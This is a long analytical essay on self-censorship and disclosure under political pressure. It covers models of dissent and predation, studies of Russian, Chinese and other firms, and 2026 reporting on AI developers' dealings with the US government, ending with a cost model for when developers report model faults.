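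People also stop saying things because they no longer believe them. Someone who has sincerely changed their mind says the same in private as in public, and doesn't return to the old opinion once the danger has passed. Outsiders may wait years for that evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apologised for a leaked memo just as the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The timing gives reason to suspect that he apologised out of fear, but he may have sincerely regretted the memo.

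A company's silence is consistent with all of these explanations, and also with having nothing to say. To detect self-censorship, a researcher needs a comparison in which little changes except the expected punishment. The researcher could compare one firm before and after a threat, compare two similar firms of which only one is exposed to the threat, or study one firm's choice between a safe message and a risky one.

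### A model of speech and punishment

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) works out mathematically when fear makes silence the best choice. The model has one authority, which may be a government or an employer, and many individuals. Each individual wants to express some level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses a level to express, a, which is at most δ.

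The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ. It notices a statement with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is its surveillance. Without any surveillance, strong statements still attract more attention than weak ones; with perfect surveillance (ν = 1), the authority notices everything. When it notices a statement that exceeds its tolerance, it imposes a punishment whose severity is ψ. The individual's payoff is

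U = β(1 − δ + a) − punishment

where β is the individual's boldness, meaning how much they care about speaking as they wish compared with staying out of trouble. The part in brackets equals 1 for someone who says everything they want to say, and falls as they hold more back. What people gain from speaking in this model is therefore only the satisfaction of having said what they think.

Suppose that the punishment is the same for every offence, large or small. Someone who wants to say more than the authority tolerates can stop at τ and be safe, or say everything. Going part of the way is never best, because the gain and the risk both rise in a straight line. Speaking out pays when

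β(δ − τ) > ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ]

If people speak out only when the gain from doing so exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, then more surveillance or harsher punishment leads fewer people to speak.

With a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, a person with a strong complaint (δ = 0.8) speaks out if their boldness is above 1.5. Someone with a milder complaint (δ = 0.4) needs a boldness above 3.5, because they have much less to gain and run nearly the same risk. Flat punishment therefore silences moderate critics, while bold people with strong complaints keep speaking.

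The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence. The authority is less likely to notice a small offence and punishes it lightly, so people with mild complaints say what they want, while people with strong ones tone them down. With the same numbers as before and a boldness of 0.8, nobody goes beyond 0.4. Someone who wants to express 0.3 does so in full, and someone who wants to express 0.8 stops at 0.4. Under flat punishment, both would stop at 0.2.

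A company that fears losing its export licence faces a nearly flat punishment, because a licence requirement takes the whole product off the market however small the provocation. If the model is right, most companies in that position are likely to keep modest complaints to themselves, while one or two bold ones complain loudly.

The authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a punishment that exceeds β × δ for every individual (or, if punishment grows with the offence, one that exceeds everyone's boldness). If people believe the threat, nobody speaks, so the authority never has to carry it out. When a ruler has punished no one in an industry for speaking, people there may therefore be free to speak or too afraid to.

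Rulers seldom know how bold their critics are, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that learns by trial and error. In each round it slightly changes its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and keeps the change if it reduces the total of the dissent people express, weighted by how much the authority minds, and the punishments it imposes. In one run with 100,000 individuals, the authority began with a low tolerance that it could not enforce, and raised it until everyone could speak, because this gave a lower total than punishing nearly everyone. After about 250 rounds it began to lower its tolerance again, this time while raising surveillance and severity. People expressed slightly less dissent at each step to stay within the limit. Punishments peaked at around round 750, when the boldest still defied the limit, and by round 5,000 almost nobody expressed any dissent.

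Boldness slows this process because the authority has to punish many bold people each time it tightens the limit, and it often retreats. Timid people fall silent with almost no punishment, so the authority keeps the change and tries another. In 50 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination of average dissent and boldness, the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed people who had moderate complaints and were bold enough on average. Once an authority has begun to raise severity successfully, though, boldness only delays suppression.

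The model fits companies imperfectly. It assumes that a punishment hurts the authority as much as the person punished, but an official can stop a company's sales with a letter. Companies also speak to win customers or influence laws, and the model includes neither motive. Its assumption that people know the authority's limits matters less, because the formulas for the best choice also work with people's guesses about those limits. A company that thinks the limits are stricter than they are will hold back remarks the authority would have ignored, and this mistake is likely when the limits depend on one person's mood.

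Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested one part of this mechanism in a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Before they answered, respondents were randomly assigned to read that the government might have access to information about their online activity, that encryption protected their answers, or neither message. The surveillance reminder raised self-censorship on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, while the privacy assurance had no detectable effect. The reminder's effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among others. Karpa suggests that those who followed foreign media knew better which questions were dangerous. The respondents were citizens with no business to lose, but if knowing the dangers makes people careful, companies with lobbyists and lawyers in the capital should be very careful.

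### An experiment with Russian media firms

Beazer, Crabtree and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Private Actors Engage in Censorship*, made a similar comparison with companies. They compiled a sample of private Russian media firms with websites from four online directories, and wrote to them posing as a customer, "Anton Volkov", advertising director of an organisation called Nash Alyans ("Our Alliance"). The email asked the monthly price of an advertisement and attached a draft. To give staff a reason to look at the draft, it also invited the firm to advise on the advertisement's size and position based on its design and content.

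The experiment used six versions of the advertisement. The text was non-political, critical of the government or more strongly critical, and each of these came with or without a call for collective action. The critical versions complained about the lack of free speech in Russia. Firms rejected advertisements with anti-government language more often than harmless ones. They also rejected calls for collective action more often, even when the cause was not political.

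Even the harmless advertisements got a positive reply less than half the time, and most firms that declined did not write back, so a single unanswered email would not have shown self-censorship. The evidence comes from comparing the replies of groups of firms that received different versions.

The supplement to *When do private actors engage in censorship* describes the few refusals that firms put in writing. Firms that rejected a non-political advertisement typically wrote that they "do not" place such material, for example because their site was about tourism, while firms that rejected a political one often wrote that they "cannot". One firm explained that it supported freedom of speech and tried to protect it on its own site, but was forced to refuse. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few emails.

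Firms might also have refused because they agreed with the government. To check, the researchers scored each website on its most favourable coverage of free speech in reports on events such as the blocking of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's blog. They detected no difference in how firms with different scores responded to the political advertisements, although the estimates for these smaller groups are very imprecise. It is also unlikely that the government ordered firms to refuse, since the organisation was fictitious and no official could have warned them about it.

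Ordinary commercial caution could also explain the refusals. Media companies in democracies turn down political advertising too, because it annoys readers and other customers, and the experiment has no democratic country for comparison. The firms were also refusing to publish someone else's words, which is not quite the same as withholding their own. Beazer and colleagues call such refusals "regime-induced private censorship". This kind of censorship matters to any company that publishes other people's findings about its products, as AI developers do when they report outside evaluators' results.

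### Jack Ma and Ant Group

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on November 2. On November 3, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. Ma did not appear in public again until January.

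The regulators had a defensible reason to act. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses from defaults. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Over the following year, the government also cracked down on private tutoring companies and the ride-hailing company Didi, whose leaders had made no such speech.

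But the regulators had known for years how Ant lent money, and had approved the listing only days before Ma spoke. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing. Most likely, Ant would have faced stricter rules anyway, and the speech determined when and how harshly regulators imposed them.

The effect on other businesspeople is harder to establish. In 2021, the founders of ByteDance and Pinduoduo, two other large internet companies, gave up their leading posts and largely withdrew from public life. Both said they wanted more time for study or research. Fear would explain their withdrawal, but so would the reasons they gave.

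### The prosecution of TÜSİAD's leaders

TÜSİAD is an association of Turkey's largest companies. At its general assembly on February 13, 2025, its chair, Orhan Turan, and the head of its advisory council, Ömer Aras, criticised the state of the rule of law, citing legal action against opposition politicians and journalists and the removal of elected mayors. Prosecutors opened an investigation within days. On February 19, President Erdoğan attacked the association in a speech, and police took both men to give statements the same day. A court released them but banned them from leaving the country. Prosecutors later charged them with attempting to influence a fair trial and spreading misleading information.

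Here the speech was the alleged offence, whereas in Ma's case it is uncertain whether the speech caused the punishment. The law itself could also explain the prosecution, because the two men had talked about open cases and Turkish law forbids attempts to influence the courts. Prosecutors were also pursuing mayors and journalists at the time, so they may have been enforcing a general intolerance of criticism rather than disciplining business. The investigation began before Erdoğan's speech, so the order of events doesn't prove that he directed it.

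The people in the Chinese and Turkish episodes did not censor themselves. These episodes can't show how many others kept quiet, but they made the threat of punishment more believable to anyone thinking of speaking.

### Asking the White House for rules

No one has run an experiment that sends AI developers randomly varied messages, so the evidence about them comes from journalists. In late June 2026, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, Politico reported that AI companies wanted a formal process for approving new models but feared that lobbying the White House too hard for one could bring export controls or other retaliation. "It feels like they’re walking on eggshells a little bit," said an adviser who works with major frontier developers, as quoted by The Next Web. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the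 same fear, but it draws on the Politico report and so doesn't corroborate it.

This is a better example of self-censorship than silence would be, because the companies' representatives told a reporter, in private or without their names, what they were reluctant to press for in public. This shows that the companies had not changed their minds. There is also no sign that anyone had ordered them to stop asking. The request contained no trade secret, and no law forbids a company to ask what the rules are.

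AI companies had few places to take the request outside the executive branch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes Congress as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections, which left the executive branch to make policy through export controls, voluntary tests and purchasing guidelines. As a result, the officials the companies wanted to question could also punish them.

The evidence is weak, though, because the adviser was anonymous and was describing other people's fears. Companies that want lighter or clearer regulation also benefit from portraying current regulation as arbitrary and frightening.

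The list of people willing to speak by name is more informative. Paul Lekas, a policy chief at the trade association that represents leading AI companies, said openly that there was "a real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing a coordinated campaign for one. Companies can complain through a trade association without being named themselves. Saif Khan, who called the government's approach "almost vibes-based", had left government. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on June 15 a group of cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, arguing that the restrictions could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. Many in the cybersecurity industry wanted the models back for their own work, but the order did not put their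 own products at risk.

Anthropic doesn't fit this division, because it had more to lose than anyone and still disputed the export controls in public. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei as a chief executive who had not sought the administration's favour in the usual ways. In the model's terms, he was unusually bold. Anthropic had also already received the punishment that others feared, so speaking out may have been less risky for it. OpenAI objected more mildly to the limits on Sol's launch and complied with them.

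After both companies' models had returned to general use, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that AI companies, with Anthropic's experience fresh in mind, had to keep the government happy. Its evidence includes a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that companies should be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". Altman may have been warning about politics, but his advice would be good under any government.

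### Warnings about catastrophe

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House advisers saw AI executives as a growing political liability because the executives kept warning of global catastrophe instead of explaining how people would benefit. The article presents this as a bipartisan complaint, but the politicians it quotes did not all have the same complaint.

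Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, objected directly to the warnings about catastrophe. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, thought the industry was out of touch and bad at selling its products. Among Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna objected to executives who, in his account, wanted the public to accept some harm in exchange for progress, and Senator Chris Murphy objected to executives' closeness to Trump. Neither Democrat asked executives to talk less about danger. The evidence from named politicians of a demand to stop talking about catastrophe therefore comes mainly from Moreno.

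*‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that Moreno sent to Amodei on October 5, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Moreno cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He also cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Moreno accused Amodei of an instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that might lead to their extinction.

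Senator Moreno's question was a fair one for any investor to ask, and asking it was not a threat. He could not take a model off the market by himself. President Trump's displeasure was more dangerous. On September 14, Trump had attacked Amodei and other executives who were calling for regulation (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

The warnings continued anyway. In August, Amodei had responded to the charge that his messages were feeding a backlash against AI. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he conceded AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, but endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. In early September, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed members of Congress (Solender, *Congress gripped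 by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published the day after Trump's attack, describes the industry's warnings as increasingly urgent. On November 30, eight weeks after Moreno's letter, Amodei published another appeal for federal regulation of all frontier developers. It made proposals in five areas, and Anthropic had already adopted some of them voluntarily. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) notes that his ideas had been received coldly outside the company.

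Amodei kept talking about AI risk, although he was the person political pressure was most likely to silence. The president had attacked him, officials had shown that they could stop his company's sales, and a stock market listing gave him a conventional excuse to say less. Some of his reasons for speaking may be commercial, since Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer and rules for the whole industry would bind its competitors too. His case is still evidence that political pressure hasn't silenced talk about risk, because a company can keep saying something politically risky if it gains enough by doing so.

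In 2026, companies mostly held back criticism of how the government was using its power, rather than talk of AI's dangers. The evidence that they withheld criticism is weaker, because it relies heavily on Politico's anonymous sources. The evidence that they did not hold back about the dangers comes disproportionately from one unusually outspoken company, and executives elsewhere who decided in September to drop a warning from a speech would have left no trace. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus about the risk of US government action, according to Stan. Companies selling shares must disclose important risks, so a cautious company may have to make a statement on this subject that it might not have volunteered.

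Public warnings about extinction are also a poor guide to what a company will admit about its own products, since a developer can keep warning about AI in general while saying very little about the faults of a particular model. An admission that a model now on sale failed a safety test gives officials a specific product to restrict, while a forecast about the whole industry over the next decade does not. Officials who wanted fewer public warnings were also angry that Anthropic had been slow to tell them about safety incidents, so they were not simply asking the company to say less.

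## Why exposed firms hide bad news

When a company admits a fault in its product, investors, customers and officials all learn about it. Investors pay more for shares in a company whose condition they can check, and customers are more willing to trust its products. But a predatory or vindictive government can use the same information to decide what to take or whom to punish. Disclosure therefore has both benefits and risks, and the risks are greater for a company that is more exposed to the government.

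Managers hide bad news even when no politician is involved. As George Mason University's *‘Nothing to see here’* (2025) explains, their pay and jobs depend on targets such as the share price, so they announce good news as soon as they can and try to delay bad news. Reporting rules and the threat of shareholder lawsuits limit the delay. Companies under closer outside monitoring disclosed bad news sooner, perhaps because their managers saw that it was leaking out anyway. To show that politics matters too, researchers need evidence that politically exposed firms hide more bad news than other firms, or that firms hide more when the news is politically dangerous.

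### A model of disclosure to a predatory government

*The Resource Curse* (Durnev and Guriev, 2008) models the trade-off mathematically. A firm knows it will earn a profit π and must raise an amount I by selling shares. It can pay C to have auditors verify the profit and then publish it, or say nothing. Investors and the government see the same information. The government then takes a share x of the profit, at a cost to itself of x²/(2P), where P measures how easily it can take profits from that industry in that country. P is high for an oil field in a country with weak property rights and low for a technology company whose value lies in its employees' skills.

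If the firm has disclosed π, the government chooses x to maximise

xπ − x²/(2P)

Raising x slightly brings the government π per unit of increase and costs it x/P per unit, so it stops where the two are equal, at x = Pπ. It then takes Pπ². If the disclosed profit doubles, the government takes four times as much.

If the firm says nothing, everyone has to guess. Let m be the average profit of the firms that say nothing. The government takes a share Pm of the silent firm's profit. Investors demand a fraction I/m of its shares for their money, whereas they would have accepted I/π if they had known the profit. The original owners therefore keep

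π − Pπ² − I − C

if the firm discloses, and

π − Pmπ − (I/m)π

if it does not.

Suppose a company will earn $80 million, needs $20 million from investors and would pay its auditors $2 million. Investors and officials assume that any company that says nothing earns $40 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the $80 million is divided for two values of P.

| | P = 0.005, discloses | P = 0.005, silent | P = 0.006, discloses | P = 0.006, silent |
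|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes | 32.0 | 16.0 | 38.4 | 19.2 |
| New investors get | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Auditors get | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Original owners keep | 26.0 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 20.8 |

At the lower value of P, silence halves what the government takes. But investors who think they are buying into a $40 million business demand half the shares instead of a quarter, which costs the owners more than silence saves them, so the company discloses. If the government were slightly more predatory, the same company would do better to stay silent.

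The example holds the guess fixed, but in the full model m depends on which firms hide. Durnev and Guriev show that firms with profits above a cut-off disclose and firms below it hide. The less profitable firms hide mainly because investors would pay less for their shares if they knew the truth. The cut-off rises, so that more firms hide, when P or the cost of an audit goes up, and it falls when firms need more outside capital. A windfall that raises every firm's profit by the same amount also leads more firms to hide, because it gives the government more reason to take from them.

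Very profitable firms can also have a reason to hide, because the amount the government takes rises with the square of the profit. With P at 0.005 and the same guess of $40 million, the owners of a company earning $100 million would keep $28 million if it disclosed and $30 million if it didn't. Durnev and Guriev exclude such cases by assuming that the most profitable firm gains more from cheaper capital than it loses by disclosing.

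In this model, firms hide good news, their profits, from a government that never punishes faults. The model fits an AI developer best when the same fact attracts both customers and officials, such as an AI system's skill at finding software flaws. The model implies that a developer should otherwise be fairly safe, because a government can't easily confiscate what the developer's researchers know. But the export controls of June 2026 show that officials can stop a developer's sales without taking anything from it.

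### Oil prices and opaque accounts

Durnev and Guriev tested their prediction on 72 industries in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. They dropped the United States from the main regressions, which cover 49 countries, because they had used American data to construct some of their measures.

They could not observe what companies were hiding, so they inferred it from the accounts and share prices of nearly 30,000 firms. Their index of opacity combines three signs:

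- the firm's accruals, which are the part of reported earnings that has not yet arrived as cash, depart erratically from what its sales and equipment would predict;
- price movements on heavy trading tend to continue the following week, which suggests that insiders are trading on information that others lack;
- the share price moves closely with the whole market, which suggests that little news about the firm itself is reaching investors.

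They measured predation by combining eight ratings of each country, including corruption, the risk of expropriation, the protection of property rights and the quality of the bureaucracy. To identify the industries a government could rob most easily, they estimated how strongly each industry's value in the United States responded to the price of oil, reasoning that windfalls are easier to take than profits that depend on managers' skill. Industries that responded more strongly had been nationalised more often since 1955, which supports this choice.

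Industries that gained from high oil prices were more opaque under more predatory governments, especially when oil was expensive. Durnev and Guriev compare Venezuela, which scores high on predation, with Norway, which scores close to zero. They estimate that the oil and gas industry is more opaque than agriculture in both countries, but the gap equals 61 percent of the average opacity score in Venezuela and 2 percent in Norway. They also estimate that investors' poorer information led to worse investment, and that Venezuela's oil industry grew 1.3 percent a year more slowly than its agriculture as a result.

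The statistical evidence is much stronger for the accounting measure alone (p < 0.01) than for the combined opacity index, where the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.09). Causation might also run the other way, if opaque monopolies lobby for weak institutions that let them keep their profits. Durnev and Guriev reply that opacity rises with the oil price, which lobbying can't explain. They add that it also rises in years when an election moves the government from right to left, and that firms don't control when elections happen.

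When Durnev and Guriev replaced the predation index with a measure of autocracy, the main effect disappeared in the regression that used oil prices (p = 0.67) and was weak in the one that used each country's oil reserves (p = 0.06). Their evidence is therefore more about predation than autocracy, and they didn't test personalism. A personalist leader may well be predatory, because few people can object, but a corrupt government run by a committee could score just as high on their index.

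### Yukos

Yukos was once Russia's largest oil company. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and his partners had acquired control through a notorious privatisation auction, then diluted the holdings of other shareholders, including the government. Once they had control, Khodorkovsky became the first of Russia's oligarchs to disclose his personal stake in a major company, and he invited respected foreigners onto the board. The company's market value rose fifteen-fold in less than four years.

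The state then expropriated Yukos completely, and the company's principal owners and managers went to prison or into exile. The official charges against Khodorkovsky were for tax fraud, but Durnev and Guriev report a widespread belief that the real causes were his political ambitions and the company's openness about its value. If so, the government learned what it could gain by taking the company from the same disclosures that had made investors rich.

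Aleksei Kondaurov, a member of the Russian parliament who had worked with Khodorkovsky, gave a different reason why transparency mattered. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that a company with Western-style management and a good international reputation could have sold a fifth of its shares to a Western firm, which would have made Khodorkovsky much more independent of the authorities. On this account, the government objected to the independence Khodorkovsky could have gained through openness, rather than to anything the company had disclosed.

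One case is not enough to distinguish these motives from a wish to remove a political rival, but other companies' share prices provide some evidence. Durnev and Guriev cite research by Goriaev and Sonin, who found that the attack on Yukos hurt the shares of transparent Russian companies more than those of opaque ones. Investors apparently thought openness had become dangerous, although transparent companies may also have had more foreign shareholders, who could sell quickly. William Browder, a fund manager and one of Khodorkovsky's harshest critics, said afterwards that the threat of nationalisation was "forcing companies to go backward with their corporate governance".

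The Yukos case is closer to personalist rule than the 49-country study is, but Vladimir Putin was still in his first term when the campaign against the company began, and he had far less control over the Russian state than he did later.

### Audits and bribes

Small private businesses face a similar danger from tax inspectors and customs officers. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* describes a study by Liu, Ullah, Wei and Xu based on World Bank surveys of more than 70,000 firms in 121 developing countries between 2006 and 2014. Firms with audited accounts reported significantly more trouble with corruption than firms without them, and more obstacles when paying taxes, applying for permits and moving goods through customs. The difference was greater in countries with weak controls on corruption.

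The researchers' explanation is that officials can obtain a firm's audited accounts when it applies to a state-owned bank for a loan or to an agency for a licence, and can then estimate how large a bribe it can afford. Alternatively, firms that hire auditors may be larger and more ambitious, and therefore deal with officials more often. The survey also records how firms describe their difficulties, not the bribes they paid.

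Many of the officials in this study probably act for themselves, so a firm in a corrupt country may fear openness even if the head of government has never heard of the firm. The study is evidence about corrupt states rather than personalist rule specifically, and a personalist executive who kept junior officials honest could in principle reduce the problem.

### Chinese companies before political events

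China's listed companies provide better evidence on why firms hide bad news. *Institutions and Information Environment of Chinese Listed Firms* (Piotroski and Wong, 2012) reports that state-controlled companies accounted for 89 percent of the value of the country's two main stock exchanges in July 2010. Former bureaucrats run many of these companies, and poor results can damage the careers of the politicians who supervise them. Managers and politicians therefore both have reason to hide losses, especially losses from spending company money on political goals.

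*Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) looked for this behaviour in share prices from 1993 to 2011. If a company reports bad news as it happens, its shares should fall in many small steps. If it saves up the bad news, its shares should hold steady until the news gets out and then crash. A period with unusually few crashes, followed by one with unusually many, therefore suggests that companies hid bad news and later released it.

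The researchers chose to study national congresses of the Communist Party and promotions of senior provincial leaders because bad news is especially damaging to politicians around these events. Companies in the affected provinces had significantly fewer stock price crashes before the events and significantly more afterwards. The effect was strongest in the last three months before the event, among companies with closer political connections, and in provinces where factions and cronyism dominated politics. Newspapers also published significantly fewer articles about the affected companies before the events. An earlier version of the research, which Piotroski and Wong summarise, also found fewer crashes at state-controlled companies during corruption investigations into provincial politicians.

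Piotroski and colleagues list several forces that should have prevented this result. Listing on a stock exchange brought foreign-style governance rules, and rival politicians had reason to leak bad news. Investors could also have treated silence before a congress as a warning and sold their shares at once, which would have made hiding bad news pointless. The pattern in the crashes implies that investors did this only in part.

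Share prices are indirect evidence, since something other than silence, such as share purchases by state-owned funds before a congress, could have steadied them. The drop in newspaper coverage supports the researchers' explanation, and so does what happened after regulators later began to allow short selling of some shares. Short sellers profit when a price falls, so they have a reason to look for bad news and spread it. Deng, Jiang and Young (2017) studied the congress and the annual meetings of China's legislature from 2002 to 2014, and found that companies hoarded less bad news around these events once traders could short their shares. The change was greatest among politically connected firms.

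Companies in these studies delayed bad news, usually by months, and then released it. Delaying news of financial losses mainly harms people who buy the shares in the meantime, but delaying news about safety can do more damage. Piotroski and Wong cite a report in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that after a company told the local government about tainted milk powder, local politicians kept the information from the public until the 2008 Beijing Olympics were over.

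China was authoritarian between 1993 and 2011 but not especially personalist. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led the country for most of that period, shared power with other senior figures much more than Xi Jinping has. The politicians whom companies were helping were mostly provincial leaders seeking promotion from the Party. Companies can therefore hide bad news for political reasons even without a personalist ruler. Because the study ends in 2011, before Xi took power, it can't show whether the problem gets worse under one.

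### Silence among protected firms

Politically connected companies also disclose less when they have little to fear. Mingyi Hung, Yongtae Kim and Siqi Li compared 208 connected firms in 24 countries with 11,466 unconnected ones between 2002 and 2004, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They counted a firm as connected if a major shareholder or senior director was a member of parliament, a minister or the head of state, or was closely related to a top official. This measure records whether a firm had such a tie, whereas the ratings Fisman used in Indonesia estimated how much of a firm's profit depended on favour.

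The study measured voluntary disclosure by management forecasts, in which a company tells investors what results it expects. Connected firms issued 77.4 percent fewer forecasts a year. Hung, Kim and Li attribute this to the protection that connections provide. Connected firms can borrow cheaply from banks that politicians influence, so they have less need to win over investors, and they are less likely to be sued for keeping quiet. The gap between connected and unconnected firms was wider where stock markets worked well and in industries where lawsuits were common, since connected firms escape the strong pressure to disclose that other firms face there. These factors explained more of the gap than corruption did.

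When an election brought a change of power, connected firms were much more likely than others to begin issuing more forecasts, but when the same side stayed in power, they issued as many as before. The increase occurred only among firms whose connection was an official or a member of parliament, not among those connected through a relative. The new forecasts covered more items and gave more explanation but were less precise, perhaps because the firms no longer knew what to expect from the government.

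Most of this evidence presumably comes from countries where voters could remove a government, so it isn't evidence about dictatorships, personalist or otherwise. But a corruption scandal in China had a similar effect. The New Zealand Asia Institute's *Disclosure of corporate information and political connections* reports research by Chen, Cheng, Gong and Tan on companies with ties to the politicians in Shanghai's 2006 pension fund scandal. Before the scandal, these companies disclosed far less than comparable firms. After their patrons fell from power, they disclosed more, while the comparison group hardly changed. The increase varied with how much each company had depended on its connections and how much bad publicity it had received.

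The Shanghai companies may have kept quiet partly because disclosure would have exposed the connection itself, and the publicity afterwards pressured them to look honest. But the new disclosures included important information that regulators had not asked for, so the researchers doubt that the disclosures were only public relations.

Investors seem to have considered political protection much more valuable to Chinese companies than a reputation for honesty. Research described by Piotroski and Wong found that shares fell by about 8.8 percent when China's securities regulator penalised a company for an accounting scandal, compared with an average of 41 percent in similar cases in the United States. But Chinese shares fell by 30.8 percent when senior managers were caught in a scandal that damaged the company's political ties, such as bribing officials.

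Political connections do not always make firms more secretive. Using Chinese data from 2003 to 2012, Lee and Wang (2016) found that politically connected directors increased the risk of a share price crash at state-controlled companies, mainly when the directors were local officials. Such directors reduced the risk at privately controlled companies, particularly if they came from the central government. Private owners and state agencies may appoint politicians for different reasons. *Channeling and dampening*, a study of Chinese non-profit organisations, suggests that political ties may also lead an organisation to publish more of what the state requires, because compliance earns it legitimacy with officials. Connected firms may therefore meet official disclosure requirements but neglect voluntary disclosure.

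### How to distinguish fear from protection

Firms without political protection avoid openness out of fear, while protected firms don't need to be open. The owners of an unprotected oil company might want to show investors their accounts but worry about who else will read them. The owners of a company with a minister on its board can raise money and avoid lawsuits without showing investors anything. The higher rate of worker deaths at politically connected Chinese companies suggests that protected firms may also have more to hide.

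Disclosure may rise after a ruler falls whether fear or political protection had kept firms quiet, because frightened firms feel safer and protected firms lose their protection. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers therefore have to look at which firms change. In the elections that Hung, Kim and Li studied, the firms that became more open were mainly those that had just lost a friend in office, which suggests protection. The transparent Russian companies whose shares did badly after the attack on Yukos illustrate fear. A firm that gains the ruler's favour should disclose more if fear had kept it quiet, but less if it no longer needs investors' trust. The studies of elections and of the Shanghai scandal could not test this because they followed firms that lost connections.

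A firm that fears the government wants to hide information from it, whereas a protected firm can tell its patron everything in private and leave the public uninformed. Piotroski and Wong note that Chinese officials can monitor state-controlled companies through internal channels and political networks, so the officials have less need for honest public accounts. A decline in public disclosure may therefore coincide with full disclosure to the government.

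A company can face both pressures. Before a Party congress, a Chinese provincial leader might protect a local company while fearing superiors in Beijing, and the company would keep quiet to help its protector. A firm that depends on one person's goodwill for protection also fears losing that protection, even if it has nothing to fear from investors or the courts.

Frightened firms and protected firms would need different reforms to become more open. Courts that prevent the government from seizing property or punishing firms arbitrarily would reassure a frightened firm, but would give a protected one no new reason to publish bad news. Private lawsuits, investors who can withhold money and short sellers looking for problems are more likely to make a protected firm open up, if its patron cannot block them too.

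## What AI developers disclose about risk, and to whom

An AI developer that finds a fault in one of its models has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. It can publish the finding, report it to a regulator under a statute, brief the head of government's staff, or let an outside evaluator find and describe the fault. These audiences can do different things with the same facts, and a personalist executive makes it riskier for the developer to be honest with some of them than with others.

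### Four audiences for bad news

When a company publishes information about a model's risks, it becomes available to everyone at once, including the executive, and the company can't take it back. The information can embarrass a leader who has said there is nothing to fear, and officials who want to restrict the model can cite it. But publication also offers some protection from a vindictive government, because officials can't easily accuse a company of hiding something that is on its website.

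When a regulator works under a statute, the law sets out which events a company must report, how soon, who may read the report and how large the fine for not reporting can be. The company can then estimate the consequences of reporting honestly. That estimate is unreliable if the executive can dismiss the regulator's head, read its files or tell it which companies to pursue. Companies therefore have more reason to trust a regulator whose leaders the executive doesn't appoint.

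Officials in the executive's own office can choose whether to use what a developer tells them about risk to help the company, punish it or do nothing. Some of them may also have a say in its licences and contracts. But a private briefing can earn goodwill, especially for a company that reports a problem before a competitor does, and the public may never learn what was disclosed.

Outside evaluators work at a company's invitation, under contract, and can't fine it or refuse it a licence. The risk to the company comes from how other people will use their findings. If an official might treat a critical report as grounds for taking a model off the market, the company has reason to pick lenient evaluators, show them less, or insist on a right to cut passages before they publish.

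### When reporting pays

Durnev and Guriev's model of disclosure dealt with profits that a government wanted to take. A simpler calculation fits faults. Suppose that reporting a fault brings a penalty worth P, perhaps in lost sales. If the company keeps quiet, there is a chance q that the fault comes out anyway, through a leak, a victim or an evaluator. The company then suffers P and a further penalty C for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when

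P < q(P + C)

or, rearranged, when

C > P(1 − q)/q

If the fault has a one in four chance of being discovered, a purely self-interested company reports it only when the penalty for concealment is more than three times the penalty for the fault itself. If the chance is one in two, the penalty for concealment only has to be larger than the penalty for the fault.

An executive who punishes developers for faulty models gives them more reason to hide faults. Penalties for concealment encourage disclosure, as do evaluators who can read a company's records and are therefore more likely to detect concealment. Statutes work mainly by fixing the penalty for concealment in advance. A personalist executive makes both penalties hard to predict and may set them lower for favoured companies.

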